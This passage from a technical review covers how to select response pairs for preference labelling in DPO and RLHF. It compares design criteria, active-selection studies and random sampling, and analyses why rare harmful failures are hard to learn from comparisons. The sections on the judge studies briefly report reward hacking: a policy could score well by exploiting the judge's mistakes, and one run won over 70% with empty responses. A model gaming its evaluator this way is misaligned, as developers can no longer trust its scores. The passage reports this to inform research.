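where the sum is over all pairs. R_ij is the effective resistance between i and j when the weight of each line is the share of comparisons that the pair receives. As in the resistor calculations for fixed sets of items, R_ij is proportional to the variance of the estimated reward gap if matches are nearly even. The criterion is therefore a weighted sum of the gap variances, and each weight is proportional to the chance that two draws from the policy produce that pair. If all responses are equally likely, it is equivalent to the A-criterion.

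For responses A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the weights are 0.081 for A and B, 0.009 for A and C, and 0.0009 for B and C, which sum to 0.0909. In the even design every R_ij is 2, so the criterion is 2 × 0.0909 = 0.182. The table compares this design with two others. Its variances assume 400 labels and nearly even matches.

| Design | Share of labels: A–B, A–C, B–C | Gap variance: A–B, A–C, B–C | Criterion (lower is better) |
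|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.020, 0.020, 0.020 | 0.182 |
| Both responses drawn from the policy | 89%, 10%, 1% | 0.011, 0.092, 0.101 | 0.182 |
| Optimised | 70%, 18%, 12% | 0.013, 0.035, 0.037 | 0.140 |

The even design needs 30% more labels than the optimised one. Drawing both responses from the policy and discarding pairs of identical responses is no better than the even design, because it uses too many labels on A and B. The optimised design is a compromise, and it measures the gaps involving C less precisely than the even design does, which is a drawback if C is dangerous.

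The possible gain increases with the size of the pool. If two of ten responses are equally likely and the other eight almost never occur, the even design needs up to nine times as many labels as the best design.

### Guessing the best policy

The best design depends on θ*, which has to be estimated from the labels. Han and colleagues therefore propose a plug-in design, which uses the reference model's parameters in place of θ*. They prove that its trace approaches the minimum as the reference model approaches the best policy. The guarantee holds only when the reference model is within a certain distance of the best policy, and that distance shrinks as the number of identifiable directions grows.

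The difference between the two policies depends on β as well as on the rewards, since training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(reward gap/β). Suppose the reference model produces A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and β is 0.1. If B's reward is 0.22 higher than the other two, B beats each of them 55% of the time, and the best policy produces A 52% of the time and B 47%. The plug-in design then needs only 7% more labels than the best design. If C's reward is 0.68 higher than the other two, C beats each of them 66% of the time, and the best policy produces C 90% of the time. The plug-in design then needs 2.3 times as many labels as the best design and about 75% more than the even design. The plug-in design therefore works well when training will adjust the reference model, but not when a response that is now rare should become the usual one.

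Han and colleagues apply the method to a language model in three steps, none of which needs labels. They represent each response by the reference model's last hidden state, then fit a linear model to the candidates' log-probabilities to approximate both matrices. Finally, they use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard iterative method for such problems, to find the probability of selecting each pair.

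### ActiveDPO

Lin and colleagues also use the policy's own gradients, but they choose pairs in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy generates new responses. The developer then selects the pair with the largest value of

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs selected so far. A large value means that the policy's implicit reward gap is uncertain in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The developer adds the pair to V, selects the next one, and retrains the policy with DPO once annotators have labelled the batch.

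A language model has too many parameters for V to be practical. Lin and colleagues therefore compute gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and randomly project these gradients onto about 8,000 dimensions. They also scale all gradients to the same norm, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

A bound on the error of the reward gap, proved for wide, fully connected networks, supports the rule. Lin and colleagues argue that the conclusion extends to transformers and report better results than existing methods on several models and datasets. The rule uses the policy's gradients, so the selection adapts to the model being trained. However, it does not include I(θ), so it gives no extra weight to errors that change the policy most.

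### Tests of the trace criterion

Han and colleagues first tested their designs on artificial problems where they knew the true reward. In one, a policy chose among a fixed set of items, with very uneven reference probabilities and similar rewards. The plug-in design did almost as well as the design based on the true θ*, and both clearly beat uniform sampling. The small reward differences favoured the plug-in design because they kept the best policy near the reference model.

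A rule that drew pairs according to the reference probabilities did much worse than even sampling and hardly improved with more labels. In the three-response example, such a rule scores about the same as the even design on the trace criterion, so the criterion alone does not explain this result. This is probably because the criterion describes small errors in large samples. An unlikely response that annotators rarely compare may win its first few comparisons by luck, and DPO can then give it far too much probability.

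In another artificial test, with 200 prompts, 16 responses to each and 12 features, the shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, depending on the budget, and 58% to 61% smaller than with ActiveDPO. But Han and colleagues ran ActiveDPO in a single batch, without the retraining and new responses it was designed to use, so the comparison with it is useful only to developers who must choose all their pairs at once.

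In the next experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one version, they selected 175 pairs from 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and averaged the results over 30 independent runs. In the other, they selected one pair for each of 175 prompts with eight responses each, and averaged over 80 independent runs. In both versions, the optimised design led to more reward on average for a given KL divergence from the reference model.

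The last experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. At budgets of 50% and 60% of the pairs, the model trained on the optimised selection had a higher win rate against the dataset's preferred responses than the baseline model did, as judged by GPT-4.1. Each example had only one pair of responses, so the experiment tested how to choose examples to label but not how to choose which responses to compare.

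The baselines in both language-model experiments were weak. For the film reviews, they were the first 175 pairs or the first two responses to each prompt, which are effectively arbitrary choices. For Anthropic's data, the baseline was the first part of the file, which could be a skewed sample if the file is ordered by type of conversation. Neither experiment compared the optimised design with Dope, ActiveDPO or another serious selection rule. The results suggest that the design is better than taking whatever comes first, but not that weighting by I(θ) caused the improvement.

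### Changing how responses are generated

A selection rule can choose only from the responses in the candidate pool. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the policy generates those responses. Let r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) be the current policy's implicit reward. An optimistic version of the policy, π⁺, multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂), and a pessimistic version, π⁻, multiplies it by exp(−r̂). Half of the time, both responses in a pair come from the ordinary policy; otherwise, one comes from π⁺ and the other from π⁻.

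In practice, the developer mixes the policy's score for each next token, h, with the reference model's score, h_ref. The policy π⁺ uses (1 + β)h − βh_ref, and π⁻ uses (1 − β)h + βh_ref. This moves π⁺ further in the direction that training has taken so far and π⁻ part of the way back toward the reference model. Each pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate on average, but requires no extra labels.

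The method corrects a mismatch between DPO and the objective J. For each pair, the DPO gradient depends on σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ̂), where Δ* is the true reward gap and Δ̂ the predicted one. The gradient of J depends on Δ* − Δ̂. The logistic curve compresses differences between wide gaps, with a slope of p̂(1 − p̂), so DPO learns too little from pairs with a predictable winner. In the exact version of Feng and colleagues' scheme, a pair's probability is proportional to

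π(A)π(B) / (p̂(1 − p̂))

Uneven pairs therefore come up more often, which is the opposite of the rule of seeking even matches. Their frequency rises by the same factor that the curve compresses them. To a first approximation, a DPO step then moves the policy in the direction that increases J fastest.

Feng and colleagues also show that, near the best policy, the scheme makes the information from the labels proportional to the policy's Fisher matrix. They call this optimal because the labels are most informative in the directions where J is most sensitive. By the trace criterion, though, matching the two matrices is not optimal. In the three-response example, it corresponds to drawing both responses from the policy, which needs 30% more labels than the optimised design.

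The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from Anthropic's data, with an existing reward model in place of annotators. In the second of two rounds of DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which would save around 40% of the labels. Its final average reward was −9.80 with a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. With β = 0.1, J was −12.30 for PILAF, −13.68 for ordinary sampling, and −12.80 for the next-best method, which drew one response from the policy and one from the reference model. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiments don't show how PILAF performs with inconsistent annotators.

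In the first round, the policy and the reference model are identical, so r̂ is zero and PILAF is the same as ordinary sampling. Han and colleagues' plug-in design is meant for that round. The two methods could therefore complement each other, although neither paper tests the combination.

### When the policy cannot match the preferences

Han and colleagues assume that the policy assigns probabilities through a softmax function, which exponentiates and rescales the scores of a finite set of responses. The design must also cover every identifiable direction, or the shortfall can remain no matter how many labels the developer buys. For neural networks, they also assume that only one set of parameters minimises the DPO loss in the limit of unlimited data, because training might otherwise produce a different policy.

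The hardest assumption to satisfy may be realizability, which requires that some setting of the parameters reproduces the best policy exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when this assumption fails, DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, weighting each pair's misfit by how often that pair was compared. The design therefore affects which policy DPO converges to, as well as how fast it converges.

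Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and a policy with a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Initially θ is 0 and the average reward is 2. Suppose β is 1 and annotators compare only the first response with the third. They prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to 1. The probability of the second response, the best one, falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls to 1.85. Unlimited labels would not help, because DPO already fits the answers to this comparison perfectly. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, θ would instead fall to about −0.43, and the average reward would rise to 2.17.

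Large language models have many more parameters, but they also have far more possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect realizability to fail in practice. They propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the DPO loss to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and report that it matches held-out human preferences better than DPO does. They also point out that two-stage RLHF cannot lower the average reward in this way. A separate reward model can represent all three rewards in the example if the labelled pairs connect the responses.

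## Experiments that test selected pairs against random pairs

Choosing pairs at random requires no model or scoring, so a selection rule is worth using only if it gives better results for the same number of labels. Two studies from 2026 tested this on language models. The best rules more than doubled the benefit of training in one study, but active selection had no consistent advantage in the other.

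### Nine selection methods and 30 models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had 30 open-weight models answer each one. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the answers varied widely in quality. Each selection method picked one pair of answers per prompt. An AI judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won.

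The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each method's pairs and measured its average gain on four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. They also trained a separate reward model on the same pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2.

Three of the methods come from research on dueling bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In the dueling version, it chooses two options at a time and finds out only which one won. Here the options are the responses to a prompt. Many bandit methods try to minimise regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. This makes sense when bad options affect people while the system learns, as in a search engine. But a method with low regret soon stops showing bad responses and compares good ones only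 with each other.

Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for every response, picks the response with the highest reward, and repeats the draw to choose its opponent. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent that produces that worst case. InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain, regardless of the responses' quality.

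Melikidze and colleagues added two methods for finding pairs with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring response from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other. All five adaptive methods use predictions from an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of an existing reward model.

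The other four methods, one of which is random selection, don't use predictions. The original UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the rest. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs responses from two Qwen 3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it needs no labels.

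| Method | Average score gap within a pair | Gain after DPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double Thompson sampling (bandit) | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax (bandit) | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| UltraFeedback rule | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
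| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the starting scores were 0.506 for the policy and 0.290 for the reward model. After DPO, the four methods with the widest gaps did far better than the rest, and the bandit methods did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found strong responses, but its winners averaged 4.86 and its losers 4.58, so the pairs gave DPO little contrast to learn from.

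Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The paper's claim that one-sixth of the data is enough is based on this result. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full original dataset.

Selected pairs may not train better reward models than random pairs. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains were +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the +0.278 from the single run with random pairs. The gains after DPO also fell, to +0.114 and +0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

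The advantage that selected pairs had over random pairs with DPO also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, random pairs gained 0.166, compared with 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. These differences are small, since SimPO results typically varied by about 0.015 between seeds. However, random selection caught up only with large datasets, so DRTS or DeltaUCB could still help a developer with a small budget.

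DeltaQwen had the highest gain after DPO without using any labels, which raises the question of what labels contributed to the other methods' gains. Large-gap rules tend to select pairs whose winner a reward model can already predict, so some of their saving may come from DPO needing contrast more than new information about preferences. DeltaQwen's pairs were much less useful for training a reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the pairs' lack of diversity.

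### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new candidates during training. The experiments used four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with prompts covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 served as judges.

The active rule first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy's responses were least predictable. Among those prompts, it selected the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. The researchers compared this rule with random selection using the same number of labels. They measured how often the judge preferred the model's responses after DPO to its responses before, and how much accuracy changed on seven general benchmarks.

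Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of 27 combinations of model, judge and dataset, and a lower one in the other 10. Random selection did better in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. For example, when GPT-5 judged Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate was 54.7% with random pairs and 49.0% with selected ones.

One cycle of generating candidates, selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. This is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies cheap labels. It matters less with human annotators because, as Lin and colleagues point out, good human labels usually cost far more than computation.

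The clearest benefit of active selection appeared in the harmlessness tests, where Gemma-2B kept more of its general ability than with random selection. With Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, random selection reduced benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.55 percentage points, while active selection increased it by 0.06. With DeBERTa, a weaker reward model, random selection reduced average accuracy by 12.35 points and active selection reduced it by 0.39.

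The evidence that active selection protects against collapse comes from only a few runs. Each of these averages covers three runs, and the results for random selection had standard deviations of 15.90 and 14.08 points. One run that lost nearly 30 points and two that lost much less would produce deviations that large. Active selection did not prevent collapse on the UltraFeedback prompts. With the Skywork reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.63 points under random selection and 9.40 under active selection. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.11 points under random selection and lost 9.42 under active selection.

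### Why the two studies disagree

The candidate pool is probably the main reason. When Melikidze and colleagues limited DRTS to responses from the 15 largest models, its gain after DPO fell from +0.112 to +0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was +0.090. A rule that selects pairs with large gaps has little effect if the pool contains few of them. Oh and colleagues drew all their candidates from one policy, whose responses were probably closer in quality. This explanation is an inference, because neither study ran the same rule on both kinds of pool.

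Two responses from a single policy can still differ widely in quality. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the difference in capability between two models from the difference in quality between two responses. The quality gap can vary enormously between pairs from the same two models, so a developer should measure it for each pair rather than infer it from the models' sizes.

The selection rules also measured the gap differently. DRTS and DeltaUCB used a separate reward model, while Oh and colleagues used the policy's implicit reward. A large implicit gap means the policy already distinguishes the two responses. If it ranks them correctly with a gap of 3, the DPO update has a weight of σ(−3), or about 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the gap is zero. Many of the selected pairs may therefore have changed the policy little.

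Oh and colleagues based their rule on work by Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026) also uses that work as a baseline, but implements its certainty rule in the opposite way, by selecting the pairs with the lowest certainty. The negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* applies to one version of active selection, as its authors acknowledge.

The studies also differed in training and judging. In online DPO, the candidates change as the policy improves, which may provide some of the benefit of selection. Oh and colleagues also used the same judge to label the pairs and calculate the win rate, so a policy could score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Melikidze and colleagues mostly used separate benchmarks. But a weak judge cannot be the whole explanation, because random selection also did better with GPT-5.

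### Uncertain pairs with a separate reward model

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, shows that active selection can also work when all the candidates come from one policy. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model generated 16 responses to each prompt. One version of the algorithm requested a label for a random pair. Another used an ensemble of 100 small networks and chose the pair whose predicted win probability varied most across them. For a question about the sentiment of a text, this rule ranked the pair "positive" and "Neutral" above the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

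The version with selected pairs achieved higher win rates. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of that tenfold reduction in labels, because the offline method also kept collecting responses from the original policy instead of the improving one. The paper's projected 1,000-fold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

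InfoMax uses almost the same criterion, yet it did worse than random selection after DPO, probably because the two studies used the labels differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on InfoMax's pairs, many of which came from small, erratic models. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to update a reward model, then trained the policy on both the labelled pair and the responses that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The policy therefore learned from wide gaps in predicted reward even when the annotator compared an uncertain pair. InfoMax's reward-model gain of +0.297, slightly above the result for random pairs, fits this explanation.

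### Tests with human labels

The first two studies both used a reward model in place of human annotators. Asghari and colleagues used one trained on human feedback. Lin and colleagues started from human-labelled datasets, but their policy generated new, unlabelled responses, so they trained a reward model to label them.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests DPO on the tenth of UltraFeedback prompts for which a reward model's predicted win probabilities varied most between pairs of responses. This led to a length-corrected win rate of 34.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The experiment did not include a random tenth, and although the paper describes it as using human annotations, UltraFeedback's labels are AI feedback. In a test that did include random selection, the top half of the prompts reached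 36.2% and a random half 34.9%.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares active and passive sampling on recorded ratings of coffees and text completions. It measures distortion, a loss in satisfaction for which 1 is ideal, in the group that fares worst. Active sampling reduced this distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 for coffee and from 1.099 to 1.070 for completions. These gains are modest, and pair selection may not account for all of them because the two methods also normalised scores differently.

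The most relevant test on human preferences is still Zhao and Jun's, in which a greedy rule predicted held-out preferences in Anthropic's data better than random selection did. With LMArena votes, adaptive sampling was about as good as uniform sampling. Such tests use answers that people have already given, so they can't show whether annotators would become slower or less consistent if a rule sent them mostly difficult pairs. The examiners who judged essays in adaptive or random pairs did answer live queries, but that study ranked essays and did not train a model.

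### Near-ties, moderate gaps or large gaps

Researchers have recommended all three kinds of pair, but they were trying to achieve different things.

| Aim | Most useful pairs |
|---|---|
| Measure the gap between two particular responses | Near-ties |
| Determine which response wins in every pair | Pairs whose winner is still uncertain |
| Estimate the weights of a reward model | Moderate gaps, with varied features |
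| Train a policy with DPO | Large reward gaps that the policy does not yet reflect |

The first three rows follow from the statistics of estimation. Shen and colleagues, for instance, recommend moderate gaps because they want to learn the reward model's weights. DPO is different because training on a label also moves the policy in a particular direction. In Feng and colleagues' analysis, the average update from a pair is proportional to the difference between the true win probability and the one the policy implies.

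At the start of training, the implicit gap is zero, so the policy implies that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of winning. A pair with a true gap of 0.2 gives an average push of only 0.05, because the worse response wins 45% of the time and many of the updates cancel out. The average push is 0.42 for a gap of 2.4 and 0.49 for a gap of 4.6. It keeps growing with the gap, but the information about a reward model's weight peaks at a gap of about 2.4. Once the policy's implicit gap matches the true one, the average push is zero.

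*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to reconcile two conflicting recommendations, which were to select pairs with a large gap according to a reward model and to select pairs with a small gap according to the policy. It subtracts the size of the policy's gap from the size of the reward model's gap and selects the pairs with the largest difference.

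They kept the top 40% of an existing dataset by this score and compared it with a random 40%. For the two models they trained, the selected pairs improved length-corrected win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by 2.5 and 6.2 points, and win rates on the Arena-Hard benchmark by 4.7 and 7.1 points. A reward model had already labelled every pair, so this experiment shows how to filter labelled data but not how many human labels a developer could avoid collecting.

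Using absolute values also provides some protection against errors in the reward model. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. The score is 0.7 with absolute values, but would be 11.7 without them, and the rule would then give this bad label high priority. But the rule may also ignore pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong, which could include dangerous mistakes.

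*Less is More* (2025) seems to disagree, since it gives low priority to any pair with a small gap by either measure. But it calculates the implicit gap with a small model already trained on some of the preferences, so that gap is a second estimate of which response is better, not a measure of what the policy still has to learn.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people give ambiguous answers both when two items are nearly identical and when they are entirely dissimilar. A large difference in content therefore doesn't guarantee a clear preference, so a developer who wants a reliable contrast needs a pair in which one response is clearly better.

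### What the benchmarks measure about harm

Melikidze and colleagues' judge scored four qualities, but harmlessness was not one of them. In the scoring guide for honesty, a response that declines to answer gets 3 out of 5. A detailed answer to a dangerous request could therefore score higher than a refusal, and a large-gap rule could select that pair. RewardBench 2 includes a safety category, but the paper compares the selection methods by their average over all categories.

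Oh and colleagues tested harmlessness directly. Each rule had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations, but a high win rate did not always mean safe and useful behaviour. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the win rate was above 70% after 500 training steps even though all 16 sampled responses were empty. Empty responses contain no dangerous instructions, but they don't help someone who asks about an overdose.

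Rare failures also have little effect on average scores. Asghari and colleagues calculated win rates over 1,000 test prompts, with one response from the trained model to each, so a single catastrophic response would lower the win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.8 points in their average DPO results as insignificant. A selection rule could therefore make a rare failure several times more common without visibly changing these results.

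Selection can also remove the prompts on which such failures occur. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a prompt with high preference variance, because some responses comply and others refuse. Their method estimates the variance from five responses. If the policy complies only 1% of the time, all five will be refusals 95% of the time. The prompt will then probably appear to have little variance, so the rule is likely to discard it.

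## Why rare failures are hard to learn from comparisons

Suppose a medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose in one response out of 10,000. If a developer chooses pairs at random for labeling, annotators will rarely see such a response. Even when they do, their labels may reveal little about how bad it is.

### A failure as a feature with a penalty

Write the reward of a response as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) − c · f(x, y)

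where f is 1 if the response contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't, c is the unknown penalty, and u covers everything else that annotators care about. The reward gap between A and B is then

u(x, A) − u(x, B) − c · (f(x, A) − f(x, B))

If neither response fails, or if both do, the last bracket is zero and c drops out. Annotators would answer the same way whether the penalty c was 0 or 1,000. Only a discordant pair, in which exactly one response fails, contains information about c.

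The other pairs help indirectly by giving a more precise estimate of u, which the developer needs to interpret the discordant pairs. But the information about c cannot exceed the sum of p(1 − p) over the discordant pairs, however many other pairs the dataset contains.

Epidemiologists face the same problem in matched studies, in which they pair each patient with a similar healthy person and check who was exposed to a suspected cause. *Addressing data privacy in matched studies via virtual pooling* gives the likelihood of one such pair, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, so pairs with equal exposure cancel out. That leaves the discordant pairs, in which only one person was exposed. According to the reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, the estimated odds ratio in the simplest case is the number of pairs in which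 only the patient was exposed divided by the number in which only the healthy person was. The penalty c can be estimated the same way. If the responses are otherwise equally good and the sound one wins 90 of 100 discordant pairs, the odds are 9 to 1, and the estimate of c is log 9, or 2.2, with a standard error of 0.33.

### How many random pairs it takes

If each response fails independently with probability q, a random pair is discordant with probability 2q(1 − q). At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is one pair in 5,000. The chance that n random pairs include no discordant pair is

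(1 − 2q(1 − q))ⁿ

which falls to 5% when n is about 15,000. Collecting 100 discordant pairs takes about 500,000 random pairs on average, and about 585,000 for a 95% chance of reaching 100.

| Failure rate | Pairs for a 95% chance of one discordant pair | Average pairs for 100 discordant pairs | Average pairs for 100 that annotators notice, if they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 5,050 | 7,200 |
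| 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 50,000 | 71,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 500,000 | 714,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 million | 50 million | 71 million |

A dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, made of random pairs of responses from a policy with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, would contain about eight pairs in which one response fails and the other doesn't.

Statisticians have found the same pattern when an outcome, rather than a feature, is rare. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the error of the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of rare cases, not of the whole sample. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, reach a similar conclusion for tests of whether two variables are related, and show that keeping a small subset of the common cases gives nearly the same power as keeping all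 of them. A developer interested only in c could likewise skip most of the 500,000 labels, but would have to know beforehand which pairs were discordant.

The calculation also assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose the policy fails half of the time on one prompt in 5,000 and never on the others. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but only one random pair in 10,000 is discordant, because when one response fails, the other often does too. If the policy always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, no pair is ever discordant. In a large enough dataset, annotators would then see the failure regularly but could never choose a response without it, unless the developer added one from another source.

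### When annotators overlook the failure

A wrong dose may look plausible to someone who isn't a doctor. Let s be the chance that an annotator notices the failure, and suppose that annotators who overlook it find the two responses equally good. The sound response then wins with probability

s · σ(c) + (1 − s) / 2

If the penalty is 4.6 and annotators notice 70% of failures (s = 0.7), they prefer the response without the failure 84% of the time instead of 99%, and a Bradley–Terry fit would put the penalty at about 1.7. Overlooked failures are therefore worse than wasted labels, because they count as evidence that the failure hardly matters. Even if the true penalty were infinite, the fitted penalty could not exceed log((1 + s)/(1 − s)), which is 2.9 when annotators notice 90% of failures.

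The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the failing response is more fluent, so annotators who overlook the failure prefer that response by a gap of 1, while those who notice the failure prefer the sound response by a gap of 4.6. If fewer than about 32% of annotators notice the failure, the failing response wins most comparisons.

More labels don't correct this. A win rate of 84% could mean that everyone notices the failure and minds it moderately, or that 70% notice it and mind it a great deal. The answers alone can't show which is true. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with an AI judge that favours long responses. Without unbiased human labels to check the judge against, more judgements only make the biased estimate more precise. A developer therefore needs separate evidence about how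 often annotators notice the failure, such as a sample that experts have checked.

### Absent, always losing, or of unknown size

Three different problems can leave a developer without a usable penalty, and each calls for a different remedy.

If no pair contains exactly one response with the failure, the likelihood is the same for every value of the penalty c, so the trained model's penalty isn't based on direct evidence about the failure. If the developer penalises large weights, c stays at zero. A neural network may do better if it has learned to give errors lower scores in general and represents the dangerous dose as an error, but it may do worse if the failing responses share features with good ones. The developer can't tell from the labels which has happened.

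If the failure appears but loses every time, separation rules out a finite estimate of c, but the labels still set a lower limit. If a failing response loses all 10 comparisons against otherwise equal responses, the developer can be 95% confident that c is at least 1.05. The limit is 3.5 for 100 losses and 5.8 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in labels raises it by only about 2.3, and no number of losses sets an upper limit.

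In DPO the same situation pushes the policy too far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the loss on a pair approaches zero only as the margin between the two responses grows without limit. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss with a target of 1/(2β) for the difference in log-ratios, which is 5 when β is 0.1. This keeps the margin finite, but the developer sets its size through β, and the target is the same whether the worse response recommends a lethal dose or contains a clumsy sentence. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), both losses control only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. A large margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the failure is rare enough.

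Finally, it may be clear which response is worse but not how much worse it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider two responses, one with an obvious spelling error and one with dangerous medical advice. Each would lose to a corrected version nearly 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two corrections as equally important.

Deciding whether a frequent small benefit outweighs a rare harm requires knowing the size of each. Suppose a change in style improves 999 responses out of 1,000 by 0.01 each and causes a failure in the other. The average benefit is about 0.01. If the penalty for the failure is 4.6, the average harm is 0.0046 and the change is worth making. If the penalty is 46, the average harm is 0.046 and it isn't. Error-free comparisons of the individual responses would be the same in both cases. Whitfill and Slocum prove that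 no method using only such ordinal labels can always find the best available model.

Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal more about the reward than error-free ones, because how often people make mistakes depends on the size of the reward gap between the options. This works only if the noise has exactly that form. The spelling example gives good reason to doubt that it does, since people can be equally sure about trivial and serious matters.

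Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators directly about the size of their preferences. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary preferences. This test favours the new labels because it also uses them as the standard, and the payments were hypothetical. The proof that such labels lead to the best model assumes that they cover every prompt and every pair of responses, so asking about size can't help with a failure that nobody sees.

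### Measuring a large penalty in two steps

A developer who finds a failing response can label it repeatedly, but comparing it with a good response yields little information per label. With a penalty of 4.6, the good response is preferred 99% of the time. Each comparison then provides 0.0099 units of information, so 1,000 comparisons estimate the penalty with a standard error of about 0.32.

An intermediate response, such as a vague answer that recommends no dose, can reduce the number of labels needed. If it is 2.3 worse than the good response and 2.3 better than the failing one, the better response in each pair wins 91% of the time, and each comparison provides 0.083 units of information. With 500 comparisons per pair, the two variances are 0.024 each and add up to 0.048, for a standard error of about 0.22. Comparing the good and failing responses directly would take about 2,100 labels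 to match this, rather than 1,000.

| Labels spent on | Comparisons | Standard error of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good against failing | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| Two equal steps of 2.3 | 500 + 500 | 0.22 |
| Three equal steps of 1.53 | 333 + 333 + 333 | 0.25 |
| Two unequal steps of 1.0 and 3.6 | 500 + 500 | 0.30 |

This ladder works because a weaker opponent gives the failing response a realistic chance of winning. Each extra step adds error, so three steps are worse than two here. A middle step helps only if the total gap exceeds about 3.3, a gap at which the better response wins 96.5% of the time.

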